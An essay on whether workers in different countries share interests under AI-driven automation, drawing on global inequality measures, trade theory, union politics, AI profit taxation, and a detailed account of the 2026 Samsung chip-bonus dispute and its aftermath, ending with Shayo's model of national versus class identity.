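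If automation moves a fifth of all wages in each country to that country's owners, workers get 32 in the richer country and 6.4 in the poorer one, while owners get 312 and 62.4. Average incomes stay at 60 and 12, so inequality between the countries is still 0.294, but inequality within them rises to about 0.401. The between-country share of total inequality falls to 42 per cent.

In *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020*, Milanovic (2024) applied this index to household surveys and found that the between-country share of inequality fell from 81 per cent in 1988 to 55 per cent in 2018. The global Gini coefficient, a more familiar measure that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 100 (one person has everything), fell from about 70 around 2000 to 60 in 2018. Growth in Asia, above all in China, caused most of this decline. In *Global Distribution of Income and its Political Meaning*,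 a set of slides for a talk, Milanovic estimated that 70 per cent of Chinese people had incomes within the American range in 2013, up from 23 per cent around 2002.

Most other poor countries remained far behind. Milanovic compared a "core" of Western Europe, North America, Oceania and Japan with a "periphery" of all other countries except China. In 2018 the core's median income was 8.2 times the periphery's after adjusting for prices, and 22.6 times at market exchange rates. Fewer than 3 per cent of people in the periphery had incomes above the core's median. By this measure, a Kenyan data labeller is much further from an American programmer than a programmer in Hangzhou is.

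The World Inequality Report's *Global inequality from 1820 to now* (2021), by economists who work with Thomas Piketty, finds instead that only around 30 per cent of global inequality lay between countries in 2020, and that a person's income group at home now matters more than nationality. The business news site Verdict gives the split as 68 per cent within countries and 32 per cent between them.

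The two sides measure income differently. Milanovic uses surveys of the income households have left after tax, but rich people tend to avoid surveys or understate what they earn. *Global Income Inequality, 1820-2020* (Chancel and Piketty, 2021) combines surveys with tax records and national accounts, and counts income before most taxes and benefits. This method finds more income at the top of each country, which raises measured inequality within countries. Milanovic replies that surveys miss mainly the top 1 or 2 per cent, that correcting for them would add only about two points to the global Gini, and that most countries have no comprehensive income tax and so no good tax data. The World Inequality Report acknowledges that its corrections for several regions are based on a limited set of countries.

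Part of the disagreement may come from the formula. Theil's other index weights each country by its share of income rather than its share of population. For the two imaginary countries before automation, it attributes 44 per cent of inequality to differences between the countries, instead of 56.5 per cent, although the incomes are the same. The World Inequality Report calls its measure "the Theil index", a name that economists use for both.

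A newer estimate uses consumption, which is easier to observe than income in poor countries. In *The present and future of global inequality*, Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026) estimate that differences between countries made up about 70 per cent of global inequality in 2000, and find that this share has fallen steadily since. They project that inequality within countries will make up more than half by the mid-2030s, although in the heading of one chart they describe this as already true.

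| | What it counts | Earlier between-country share | Latest between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milanovic | Household income after tax, from surveys | 81% in 1988 | 55% in 2018 |
| World Inequality Report | National income before most taxes, with tax data | Over 55% in 1980 | About 30% in 2020 |
| Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues | Consumption | About 70% in 2000 | Under 50% by the mid-2030s (projected) |

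All three find that the share is falling. Economists can reasonably disagree about whether it is above or below half today, because the answer depends on which data and methods they choose.

### Why the shares do not settle the argument

In 2013, Milanovic used such figures to argue that "proletarian solidarity is dead" because the global proletariat no longer exists. Around 1870, differences within countries explained more than two-thirds of global inequality, so Marx could plausibly say that poor people everywhere were in the same position. By 2000, differences between countries explained more than two-thirds. In later slides, Milanovic said that both divisions mattered, since the gaps between countries were shrinking and those within them were growing.

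This reasoning fits poorly with what happened in 1914. By Milanovic's own later estimates, more than half of the world's inequality in 1910 was within countries. German, French and British workers were closer in income to each other than to workers in India, but they still fought each other. Since similar incomes did not produce solidarity then, the falling share of inequality between countries is weak grounds for expecting it now.

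More fundamentally, a share of inequality describes how far apart people's incomes are, whereas their interests depend on the options available to them. In the two-country example, workers in both countries lose a fifth of their wages to automation. They shared an interest in preventing that loss when 56.5 per cent of inequality lay between their countries, and they would have shared it at 95 per cent. A rule that moved jobs from the poor country to the rich one would put their interests in conflict at any share. Automation also leaves the ratio of their wages at five to one, although the between-country share falls by 14 percentage points.

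Workers in different countries have conflicting interests if a gain for one group causes a loss for the other. This would most likely happen through trade, migration, offshoring or taxation.

### Trade and wages

Between 1988 and 2008, real incomes grew quickly around the middle of the world's income distribution, where most people were Asian, and at the very top. They barely grew around the 80th to 90th percentiles. About 365 million of the 420 million people who started in that range lived in rich countries, mostly in the lower half of their own country's distribution. This pattern is consistent with Chinese workers gaining at the expense of American and Italian ones, but also with domestic causes such as lower taxes on the rich and technology that favours skilled people. Milanovic suspects that both played a part.

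Trade theory partly supports the suspicion. In 1941 the economists Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson proved that, under certain assumptions, opening a rich country to trade makes its workers worse off. Such a country has plenty of capital but few workers, so it imports goods that need a lot of labour, such as clothes, and exports goods that need a lot of capital, such as machines. Cheap imports shrink the clothing industry, which lays off many workers for each unit of capital it releases. The machine industry uses fewer workers per unit of capital, so it will hire them all only if wages fall.

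A simple example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that wages make up three-quarters of the cost of clothes and one-quarter of the cost of machines, that the return on capital makes up the rest, and that competition keeps prices equal to costs. If imports cut the price of clothes by 10 per cent and leave the price of machines unchanged, wages must fall by 15 per cent and the return on capital must rise by 5 per cent for prices to equal costs again. Because wages fall by more than the price of clothes, workers are worse off even if they spend all their wages on clothes.

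In the poor country, by contrast, workers gain from trade and owners lose. Workers in the two countries therefore disagree about whether to have free trade or a tariff, and each group wants the same policy as the other country's owners. If the theorem described the world well, it would almost completely refute premise (1) where trade is concerned.

The evidence supports the theorem only in part. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports, with lasting damage to the towns that had made the same goods. That supports the theorem's prediction for rich countries. Its prediction for poor countries has less support. A 2007 review by Pinelopi Goldberg and Nina Pavcnik found that inequality had risen in many developing countries as they opened to trade,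 although the theorem predicts that less-skilled workers there should catch up.

The theorem also treats all labour as one kind. Skilled workers are plentiful in rich countries, so if they are counted separately from unskilled workers, they tend to gain from trade along with capital. An AI researcher in San Francisco who sells to the whole world and a garment worker in Los Angeles then have opposing interests in trade. And the theorem assumes that workers can move freely between industries. A steelworker who cannot easily change industries wants whatever helps the steel industry, so he usually agrees with his employer about tariffs.

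### Cheaper workers at home and abroad

In *A Theory of Ethnic Antagonism: The Split Labor Market* (1972), the sociologist Edna Bonacich studied a more direct kind of competition and asked why higher-paid workers have so often tried to exclude workers of another race or nationality. Her explanation starts with the split labour market, in which two groups of workers cost an employer different amounts for the same work, or would if they did the same work. That cost includes wages, recruitment, housing, training and the risk of strikes.

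Three parties then have different interests. Employers want the cheapest labour they can get. Cheaper workers want jobs, and often accept low pay because they are poor, lack information or political rights, or plan to go home soon. Higher-paid workers fear that the cheaper workers will replace them or lower their pay. If they are strong enough, they either keep the cheaper group out, as Australian workers did with Asian immigrants, or reserve the better jobs for themselves, as white miners did in South Africa. On this account, Morris Hillquit's proposal at Stuttgart to limit Asian immigration was a fairly typical product of a split market.

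Bonacich's theory gives internationalists some reason for hope. If the antagonism between higher-paid and lower-paid workers comes from the difference in the price of their labour, closing that gap should remove much of it. Higher-paid workers can try to close the gap by helping lower-paid workers organise. But this takes time, and lower-paid workers may lose their main advantage with employers if the gap closes too quickly.

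The H-1B visa shows how a state can divide workers. Visa holders depend on their employer for the right to stay, so they are less likely to strike or ask for a rise, which makes them cheaper to employ even on the same salary. Studies disagree about how the visa affects other workers. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared firms that won and lost the visa lottery and found that the extra visa holders largely displaced other employees at the winning firms. Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber compared American cities and found that foreign scientists and engineers raised the wages of graduates born in the United States. Both results could be true if a firm hires a foreign engineer in place of a local one but the city as a whole gains from having more engineers.

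Offshoring splits the labour market without anyone having to move. Data labellers in Nairobi compete with people in Europe and the United States whose living costs are many times higher. AI complicates this rivalry because a program that answers customer calls can replace a worker in Manila as easily as one in Texas, and perhaps sooner.

### What unions ask for

Unions take positions on trade that protect their members' jobs. The United Auto Workers, the American car workers' union, applauded the Trump administration's tariffs on imported cars in March 2025. Unifor, the Canadian car workers' union, fought the same tariffs because its members build cars for American buyers. In Germany, IG Metall opposed European tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024. German carmakers sold many cars in China and feared retaliation, so their workers had more to lose than to gain from the tariffs.

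The United Steelworkers is an exception to the rule that unions side with their own country. It has long wanted protection against Chinese steel, but in 2025 it objected to tariffs on Canada, where it has many members. Its Canadian and American members make the same product and could easily have become rivals. Because they belong to the same union, its leaders had a reason to look for a policy that suited both.

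American unions have changed their position on foreign workers considerably. The American Federation of Labor campaigned for decades to keep Chinese workers out. In 2000 its successor, the AFL-CIO, called for an amnesty for undocumented immigrants because it had concluded that employers could use their fear of deportation against all workers. Its department for professional employees has criticised the H-1B programme, but has asked that visa holders get higher pay and more freedom to change jobs, which would narrow the difference in the price of labour that Bonacich described. In October 2025 the UAW joined a lawsuit against a new $100,000 fee for H-1B petitions. The union now represents tens of thousands of university researchers, many of them foreign, so it opposed this barrier to foreign scientists within a year of supporting barriers to foreign cars.

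The Communications Workers of America, whose members include call-centre staff, backs a 2025 bill that would penalise companies for moving call centres abroad. The bill would also require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them ask for a person in the United States. For the union's members, a lower-paid worker in Manila and a chatbot are much the same threat. A call-centre worker in Manila would presumably welcome the rules on chatbots but dislike the rest of the bill.

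Export controls also divide workers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls reduce suppliers' sales, and perhaps jobs, but protect workers at companies that compete with Chinese chipmakers. If they also slow China's military progress, most Americans may feel safer, whatever their job. American unions appear to have said much less about chip controls than about tariffs, probably because Nvidia and the large American makers of chip equipment have hardly any union members. In 2022 the AFL-CIO did support a related proposal for the government to screen American companies' investments in critical industries in China and other rival states. It presented this mainly as a way to keep production and jobs at home.

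*Captured by the Flag*, a 2021 article in Labor Notes, an American magazine for union activists, makes the internationalist reply that American workers have more in common with workers abroad than with American bosses and politicians. It argues that "the nationality of our employers is not the problem", since American companies spent decades fighting unions and moving work elsewhere. It adds that the Chinese government uses tension with the United States to justify denying its own workers their rights. It proposes that unions organise across borders at shared employers, along supply chains, and in trades such as food delivery where workers in many countries have similar complaints.

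The best part of the reply is its history of American unions. After the Second World War, they supported their government's foreign policy and expected a share of the country's success in return. When employers turned on them in the late 1970s, the unions had few allies abroad, and their country's wealth did not protect them. Workers who side with their nation may not receive the share of its gains they are counting on. But the article offers no answer for workers whose jobs are about to move to a country with lower wages. Better pay abroad would help, as Bonacich's theory implies, but it could take a generation, whereas a president can impose a tariff simply by signing an order.

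### Who could tax the profits of AI

If AI replaces a large amount of labour, income will move from wages to profits, and workers everywhere will depend more on whoever can tax those profits. Workers may also lose bargaining power. The largest AI companies are currently American or Chinese. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues report that about half a million people with assets of more than $30 million each dominate the ownership of AI businesses. Most workers in the United States would therefore gain little from the profits directly, but their government could tax those profits, while Kenya's government mostly could not.

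Suppose again that workers in both imaginary countries lose a fifth of their wages to automation, but that people in the rich country own all the AI, so the poor country's lost wages go abroad as profits. How workers fare then depends largely on what governments do with the new profits. The figures below assume that automation does not increase total output and that a government that taxes the new profits takes all of them and pays them to workers.

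| | Worker in the rich country | Worker in the poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 8 |
| Owners keep the new profits | 32 | 6.4 |
| The rich country taxes them for its own workers | 41.6 | 6.4 |
| Workers in both countries share them equally | 36.8 | 11.2 |

If the owners keep all the profits, workers in both countries lose and have a common interest in stopping or slowing automation. If the rich country's government taxes the profits for the benefit of its own people, its workers end up 1.6 better off than before, the same amount that each worker in the poor country loses. The rich country's workers would then favour the automation that the poor country's workers want to stop. Real automation would also increase output, so everybody could gain in principle, but workers would still disagree about who should get the extra.

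Workers in a rich country can't count on their government to redistribute income to them. The World Inequality Report's *Political Cleavages* (2026) finds that former manual workers have always held few seats in the American, British and French parliaments and now hold even fewer. It also argues that voters' divisions over education and region have made it harder to assemble majorities for redistribution. Still, rich countries do redistribute. In Europe, the average income of the top tenth is about nineteen times that of the bottom half before taxes and benefits, and about ten times after. Taxes and benefits narrow the gap much less in Sub-Saharan Africa. The World Inequality Report's *Global economic inequality* (2021) attributes such differences partly to poor countries' inability to raise enough tax.

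International tax rules make it even harder for countries that use AI but do not produce it to tax the companies that sell it. A state can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a substantial presence there, and a company can sell software with very little. Some governments have tried taxing digital sales instead. Canada dropped its version in June 2025, after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. In January 2026 the countries that had agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinationals exempted American groups from its main provisions. Kenya would probably find it at least as hard as Canada did to resist American pressure.

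Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could hurt poor countries in two ways, by making their cheap labour less valuable and by concentrating profits in the few countries that lead in the technology. As one remedy, the World Inequality Report suggests collecting some of the tax on multinationals and billionaires globally and dividing it among countries by population. In the example, workers in both countries would prefer an equal division to letting the owners keep everything, so they could campaign for it together. But workers in the rich country would gain even more if their own government kept the money, and for now only their government can collect it.

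## What workers gain from their own firm

Employers can share the profits of AI with their workers directly, without government involvement, and some now pay them enormous sums. A researcher at a successful AI company, or a technician at the plant that makes its memory chips, may gain more from the employer's success than from anything the state or workers abroad could offer. Premise (1) would then fail for these workers even if nationality did not matter.

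### Why some firms pay more for the same work

A rent is income above what a worker or firm needs to stay in its present activity. Profitable firms often share their rents with their staff, so two people who do the same work can earn different amounts. Managers may share because the staff could strike, because training replacements is expensive, or because well-paid people leave less often. Economists call this rent-sharing, and a simple model of it is

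w = w₀ + β(q − w₀)

Here w is the wage, w₀ is what the worker could earn elsewhere, q is what the worker brings in after the firm's other costs, and β is the share of the difference that goes to the worker.

Suppose a worker could earn 60 elsewhere, brings in 100 for the firm (q), and is paid the 60 plus 30 per cent of the difference. The wage is then 72. If q rises by 10, the wage rises to 75. If pay at other firms rises by 10 instead, the wage rises to 79. This worker therefore gains more from a rise in workers' pay generally than from an equal rise in q. But pay across a whole country rarely moves fast, whereas a boom can multiply q within a year. If q rose to 1,000, the wage would be 342.

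In this model, the worker and the owners both want q to rise, whether through better products or a ban on a foreign competitor, but they disagree about β.

In most industries, a firm's success raises its workers' pay only slightly. Most of the estimates that David Card, Ana Rute Cardoso, Jörg Heining and Patrick Kline reviewed in 2018 implied that a firm with twice the value added per worker pays about 4 to 11 per cent more. Kline and three other economists later compared American firms whose valuable patent applications succeeded with firms whose applications failed. Workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar that a patent brought in. Staff employed since the application got roughly twice that share, while starting pay hardly changed. The gains went mostly to men and to people in the top half of the earnings distribution.

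A gain of a few per cent is small compared with the 170 per cent that a Bolivian could gain by working in the United States. For most workers, the country they work in matters far more than their employer. The companies at the centre of the AI boom are different because their profits per employee are very large.

### Employees with scarce skills and shares

An employee who earns a million dollars a year does not fit easily into either of Marx's two classes. In the 1970s the American Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright proposed that some people occupy "contradictory class locations", sharing some interests with workers and others with owners. His main example was managers, who sell their labour but also give orders to other employees. In *Classes* (1985) and *Class Counts* (1997) he put experts in a similar position. Employers pay them a rent because their skills are scarce and the quality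 of their work is hard to check. Experts can save part of this rent and buy shares, which makes them small owners as well.

The British sociologist John Goldthorpe explained the same jobs without a theory of exploitation. He argued that employers who cannot supervise people closely promise them future rewards, such as promotion and pensions, to keep them loyal. Stock options work similarly. They give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually in stages over several years, so employees profit if the company grows but lose any options they have not yet earned if they leave.

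Wright's idea describes a conflict of interests, but it is not enough to predict which side will prevail. At the leading AI companies, or frontier labs, an employee's shares can easily be worth more than the salary. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. That October, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Competition for a few researchers pushed pay higher still, and Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old about $250 million over four years.

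A researcher with $5 million in OpenAI shares would lose $500,000, probably more than her annual salary, if a safety rule delayed the next model and cut the company's value by a tenth. She might support the rule anyway, but it would be against her financial interest. A researcher at Google DeepMind with the same amount in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would lose much less from a comparable delay, because Alphabet also earns a great deal from advertising. Opposing a single military contract would barely affect the value of his shares.

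Shares may change how much an AI worker stands to lose from automation. If AI could do her research, her scarce skill would lose its value, but her shares might rise sharply. Someone with few shares, such as a recent recruit or a contractor, would have little to offset that loss.

Two episodes at OpenAI are consistent with this reasoning. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. They had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the crisis endangered the sale. Many also trusted Altman or disliked how the board had acted, so money was probably only part of the reason.

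The second episode became public in May 2024, when Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worried about the company's approach to safety, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that employees can act against their financial interest, but few would take that risk.

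### Samsung's chip workers ask for a share

AI researchers are few and unusually well placed. The 2026 Samsung Electronics dispute is a broader test because it involved tens of thousands of people, many of them in ordinary factory jobs.

Samsung and its rival SK hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, according to WDEF's *Samsung's union puts off strike after reaching last-minute wage deal with management*. AI systems need huge numbers of these chips, and in the first quarter of 2026 Samsung's operating profit rose eightfold to a record 57.2 trillion won ($38 billion). SK hynix had already agreed to put 10 per cent of its operating profit into bonuses. Samsung's union complained that SK hynix's bonuses the year before had been three times as large as its own members', as Engadget's *Samsung union suspends strike after reaching tentative deal on bonuses* reports, and some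 Samsung staff had moved to SK hynix. By May the union had more than 70,000 members, according to UPI's *Samsung Electronics averts strike with new wage deal*.

The union first asked for 20 per cent of operating profit and later for 15 per cent, according to Lim (2026) in *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*. It also wanted Samsung to abolish a rule that capped bonuses at half of annual salary. Samsung called the demands excessive because chip profits rise and fall sharply. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung narrowly avoids 18-day chip strike after last-minute wage deal* adds the objection that the company's memory business was booming while its other chip operations were much weaker.

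Talks collapsed in February and March. In a March vote, 93.1 per cent of the members who voted across three unions authorised a strike, and about 48,000 people were due to stop work for 18 days from 21 May.

The government treated the threatened strike as a national emergency. Samsung accounts for nearly a quarter of South Korea's exports, and Prime Minister Kim Min-seok warned that a single day's stoppage could cost 1 trillion won, according to Reuters' *South Korea says it will pursue all options to avoid Samsung strike* (2026). He said the total could reach 100 trillion won if the company had to throw away half-finished wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts chips. The union disputed the government's figures, according to Quartz (2026). But its leader, Choi Seung-ho, had told a rally in April that an 18-day strike would mean losing 18 trillion won in operating profit, which matches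 Kim's figure of 1 trillion won a day.

South Korean law lets the labour minister suspend a strike for 30 days if it threatens the economy. The industry minister said this step would be unavoidable if a strike began. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Junggwan*, the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, a former union activist, was more cautious and urged the union to settle. He then joined the negotiations himself, which ministers very rarely do in a dispute at one company, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, apologised publicly and asked everyone to "move in one direction" (Financial News, 2026).

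The two sides settled late on 20 May, hours before the strike was due to start. Samsung agreed to set aside 10.5 per cent of the chip division's profit for an uncapped special bonus, and a further 1.5 per cent in cash. According to Human Resources Online's *Samsung Electronics union calls off planned 18-day strike* (2026), Samsung will pay the special bonus in its own shares for at least ten years, provided the division earns more than 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and 100 trillion a year after that. Employees must also hold the shares for some time before selling them. Members ratified the deal on 27 May, with more than 70 per cent in favour, according to the Korean news service Newspim.

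Estimates of the bonus vary with who is counted. A company official expected chip employees to get an average of 509 million won ($338,000), according to B360's *Samsung chip employees to get average $338,000 bonus under strike deal* (2026). Reuters' *Samsung shares soar as strike averted* (2026) gives around $416,000 for some workers. SK hynix expects even more. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company forecasts an operating profit of 250 trillion won for 2026. That is about 7 billion won for each of its 35,000 employees, and a tenth of that is roughly 700 million won, or half a million dollars.

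These workers won their money by threatening their employer, so the dispute does not show loyalty to the firm. In the model's terms, they fought over β, and the settlement then gave them a stake in q. For a decade they will gain from whatever keeps memory-chip profits high, such as American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers or rapid data-centre construction. An international limit on how much computing power companies may use for AI could cost them most of their bonus.

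### The split inside Samsung

Samsung gave its other employees, who make phones, televisions and household appliances, about 6 million won each in shares. The best-paid chip staff could expect a hundred times as much. Many workers in the device division left Samsung's largest union. Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) puts the loss at about 18,000 members and reports that the union stopped representing a majority of Samsung's workforce on 4 June. Tech Times is not an especially strong source, but *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) also describes a sharp drop, and the union had only 53,595 members by December.

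Many device workers joined a rival union, the Samsung Electronics Company Union. By mid-July it had 28,569 members, about 55 per cent of the device division's workforce, and was organising a rally under the slogan "same company, same rights", according to the South China Morning Post. Another union put up a memorial altar for the division, which it said management had abandoned.

Workers in Samsung's device division base their argument partly on past sacrifice. Device profits helped pay for chip plants in earlier years, and in 2023, when the chip division lost about 15 trillion won, Samsung still raised its staff's wages by 4 per cent. Expensive memory also hurts the device division, which has to buy chips for its phones. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* that the device division's operating profit fell from 8 trillion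 won to 2.1 trillion in the first half of 2026, while the chip division made a record 142.9 trillion.

The company replies that rewards should follow each division's results. An opposition politician pressed Choi about 2023 at a parliamentary hearing in October. Choi answered that chip workers had received no bonus that year and that management decides on investment, according to 권 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*.

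By a rough calculation, solidarity inside Samsung would have cost the average chip worker some 200 million won, or $130,000. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that about 60 per cent of the company's workforce qualifies for the chip bonus. If everyone had shared the money equally, each person would have received about 308 million won, and the average device worker would have gained about 300 million.

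Equal sharing might have insured chip workers against a downturn. Kim Dae-jong, a business professor whom Lee quotes, thinks the chip business could enter one around 2031, when the device division might again have to support it. But nobody could guarantee that device workers would share their profits then, so a bonus this year was worth more to chip workers than possible help later.

The two groups moved further apart instead. The device union demanded 1,000 Samsung shares for each device worker, at a total cost of more than 12 trillion won. That is almost six times what the device division earned in half a year, so the money would have had to come from chip profits. The largest union refused to bargain jointly in 2027 and in September limited membership to chip staff (박, 2026, *삼성전자 양대 노조, 0시 나란히 교섭 요구…2027년 임단협 시동*). In early December a third union, with members in both divisions, voted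 to reject the chip bonus clause and prepare legal action. All its delegates from the chip division resigned in protest (박, 2026, *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효"*).

There are also disputes within each division. Samsung now has seven unions, and the largest has had to win back chip staff outside the memory business, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback*. Among device workers, the mobile-phone unit received an ordinary profit bonus of 50 per cent of salary for 2025, while the television and appliance units received 12 per cent, according to 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 삼성전자 임단협, 12월 '물밑 협의'가 관건*.

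The firm-centred view therefore uses too large a unit in this case. Workers sided with whichever part of the company earned the profits they could claim. People with the same employer, the same nationality and often the same workplace could not agree to share a windfall, which is equally awkward for internationalists and for anyone who expects national loyalty to hold workers together.

### The plant in Honam

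The chip workers' union soon came into conflict with the state's plans for the industry. On 30 June the government and Samsung announced a project in Honam, the south-western region around Gwangju. Samsung is to invest 425 trillion won there, most of it in two new chip plants on the site of a military airport. *삼성전자 초기업노조 "조합원 84%, 호남 반도체 투자 반대"* (박, 2026) reports a survey published by the union in which 84 per cent of its members, with transfers, working conditions and pay in mind, opposed the project. The union asked for three-way talks with the company and the government, questioned whether the region would have enough electricity, and criticised plans to exempt chip staff from the 52-hour limit on the working week.

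The union ran the survey itself, so the exact percentage means little, but the conflict is real. Someone with a home and children at school near Seoul could lose a good deal if Samsung moved the job to Gwangju, while a young person there might be delighted to apply for it. The union also said that Samsung's managers had privately called the project a burden. If so, the workers and their employer agreed more with each other on this issue than with the government or the people in Honam who hoped for work.

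The union relied on a law in force since March, which allows bargaining over management decisions that affect working conditions. On 3 September the labour ministry issued guidelines that narrowed this right. According to The Korea Times' *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining* (2026), Samsung does not have to bargain over the new plants while their effect on its staff remains uncertain, but it must if it restructures its workforce to relocate people. Unions also may not strike for a fixed percentage of profit, and the labour minister confirmed that the planned strike at Samsung would have been illegal under this rule. He worried that such demands would discourage foreign investors.

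The guidelines also exclude a company's decision to introduce AI from industrial disputes, although unions may dispute transfers that foreseeably result from it. *'N% 성과급'에 선 그은 정부…노동계·경제계 모두 반발* (박, 2026) reports that both unions and business groups objected. A major union federation called the distinction between profit-linked and salary-linked bonuses arbitrary, while business groups wanted the ministry to rule out disputes over transfers too. The guidelines do not apply to past agreements, so the chip workers kept their bonus, but workers elsewhere would find it harder to win a similar one.

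### Whether other workers gained

A defender of class solidarity can reply that Samsung's workers helped others by showing what was possible. SK hynix's bonuses had prompted their own campaign, and similar demands spread quickly after they won. Kakao, a messaging company, had its first strike in June over a demand for up to 15 per cent of operating profit, according to The Straits Times. Hyundai Motor's assembly workers stopped work for part of three days in July and wanted up to 30 per cent of consolidated profit. Unions at a shipbuilder and a telecom company asked for at least 30 per cent of operating profit, and workers at Hanwha Aerospace wanted an end to bonus caps.

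The rent-sharing model gives this reply some support. When SK hynix pays more, a Samsung engineer can threaten to move there, so w₀ rises and Samsung has to respond. The effect is strongest for workers the richer company might hire. A Hyundai welder can't easily get a job making memory chips, but he may still decide his own employer has been stingy. Unions also often use a well-known settlement as a standard for their own.

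But employers may not agree to these demands, and Nam (2026), in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, expects that such bonuses will not become the norm. More seriously, a percentage of profit is worth little at a company that barely makes one. An employee of a struggling parts supplier gains nothing from such a demand, and the supplier may even face pressure to cut prices so that a bigger customer can afford its bonuses. At the October hearing, Choi said only that he would think about subcontractors' contribution during the 2027 talks.

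Other Korean unions made a broader demand that summer. On 15 July the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, one of the country's two main federations, rallied in Seoul for subcontracted workers' right to bargain directly with the large companies that use their labour. That right would help people who have no windfall to share. The demand also fits premise (1) better than the Samsung dispute does, because subcontracted workers at many companies would gain from the same rule.

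There is less evidence that the Samsung settlement helped workers abroad. The profit-sharing demands that The Straits Times lists are all Korean. It also mentions Australian dockers who want a shorter week in return for higher efficiency, and a European trade union body that wants laws on AI at work, but it does not trace either demand to Samsung. Both demands would be easier to share across borders than a bonus, because neither depends on how much one company earned that year.

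## When people identify with a nation and when with a class

Samsung's chip and device workers had the same employer and the same nationality, but they still became rivals. Any worker belongs to many groups. A technician at a chip plant is a Korean, an employee, a union member and perhaps a Catholic, and she may act on one of these memberships while hardly thinking about the others. According to premise (2), workers can come to see themselves as part of a group that includes workers abroad. Whether they do depends on how people come to identify with groups, which psychologists have studied in experiments since the late 1960s.

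In a well-known experiment, researchers split strangers into two groups by a trivial attribute and ask each person to divide money between two others. People cannot gain from their own decisions, yet they consistently favour their own group, and many will even accept less money for it to widen its lead over the other. People also identify more with prestigious groups. University students with two main subjects, for example, identify more with the department of higher standing.

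*A Model of Social Identity with an Application to Political Economy* (Shayo, 2009) builds these findings into an economic model of nation, class and taxes. It is the most precise account of when people identify with their nation and when with their class, but it leaves out foreign workers.

### Income, distance and status

To identify with a group, in this model, is to care about its status and to want to resemble its members. A person who identifies with group J has utility

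U = own income − β × (distance from J)² + γ × (status of J)

Income here means income after taxes and benefits. β and γ are positive numbers: β measures how much people mind distance, and γ measures how much they value status.

Distance is how different a person feels from the typical member of the group in attributes such as income, language or accent. Each attribute is weighted by the attention people pay to it. The weights add up to one, so anything that draws attention to a common language takes attention away from income.

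A group's status is its income minus the income of the group it compares itself with, plus any prestige from other sources, such as military power. The rich and the poor compare themselves with each other, and the nation compares itself with another nation.

People then vote on a tax rate. A social identity equilibrium is a situation in which nobody would be better off voting differently or identifying with a different group, given what everyone else is doing. Shayo uses the equilibrium to describe where the process settles, and doesn't think that people deliberately choose an identity.

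### One country, two outcomes

In his numerical example, 70 per cent of a nation's people earn 50 and the rest earn 150, so the average income is 80. The government taxes all incomes at a rate t and pays the money back in equal grants. Taxation wastes some of the money, so each grant is 80(t − t²/2). A poor person ends up with 50(1 − t) + 80(t − t²/2), which is highest at a tax rate of 37.5 per cent. Poor voters who cared only about their own income would choose that rate, and as the majority they would get it.

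Now let them care about a group as well, with γ at 0.1. The status of the poor is their income minus that of the rich, or −100(1 − t), which improves as taxes rise. Poor voters who identify with their class therefore want a higher tax of 50 per cent. The nation's status is its average income minus 100, the income of a foreign rival. Average income falls as taxes rise, because of the waste, so poor voters who identify with the nation want a lower tax of about 34 per cent.

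| | Tax of 34% | Tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Income of a poor person | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| Income of a rich person | 121.5 | 105.0 |
| Status of the nation | −24.6 | −30.0 |
| Status of the poor | −65.9 | −50.0 |
| Nation's lead in status over the poor | 41.3 | 20.0 |

A poor person resembles other poor people more than the average citizen, so she will identify with the nation only if its status exceeds that of the poor by enough to make up for the greater distance. Her income differs from the national average by 30. If income has a weight of 0.03 and β equals γ, the lead in status she requires is 0.03 × 30², or 27. With a tax of 34 per cent the lead is 41.3, so she identifies with the nation and votes to keep that rate. With a tax of 50 per cent the lead is only 20, so she identifies with her class and votes to keep the higher rate. Either outcome sustains itself once it exists, and either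 is possible with the same pre-tax incomes.

The example doesn't support the common description of class identity as workers waking up to their interests. Poor voters who identify with their class get 55.0, slightly less than the 55.6 they could have had, because they are willing to accept a small loss to bring the rich down. They lose almost nothing by identifying with the nation in this example. So a worker could understand her interests perfectly and identify with either group.

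### What a foreign threat would do

Shayo argues that a common threat or a conflict with another nation makes people more aware of what they share with their compatriots, which reduces their distance from the nation. He adds that elites who want to weaken demands for redistribution may therefore have an incentive to exaggerate such threats.

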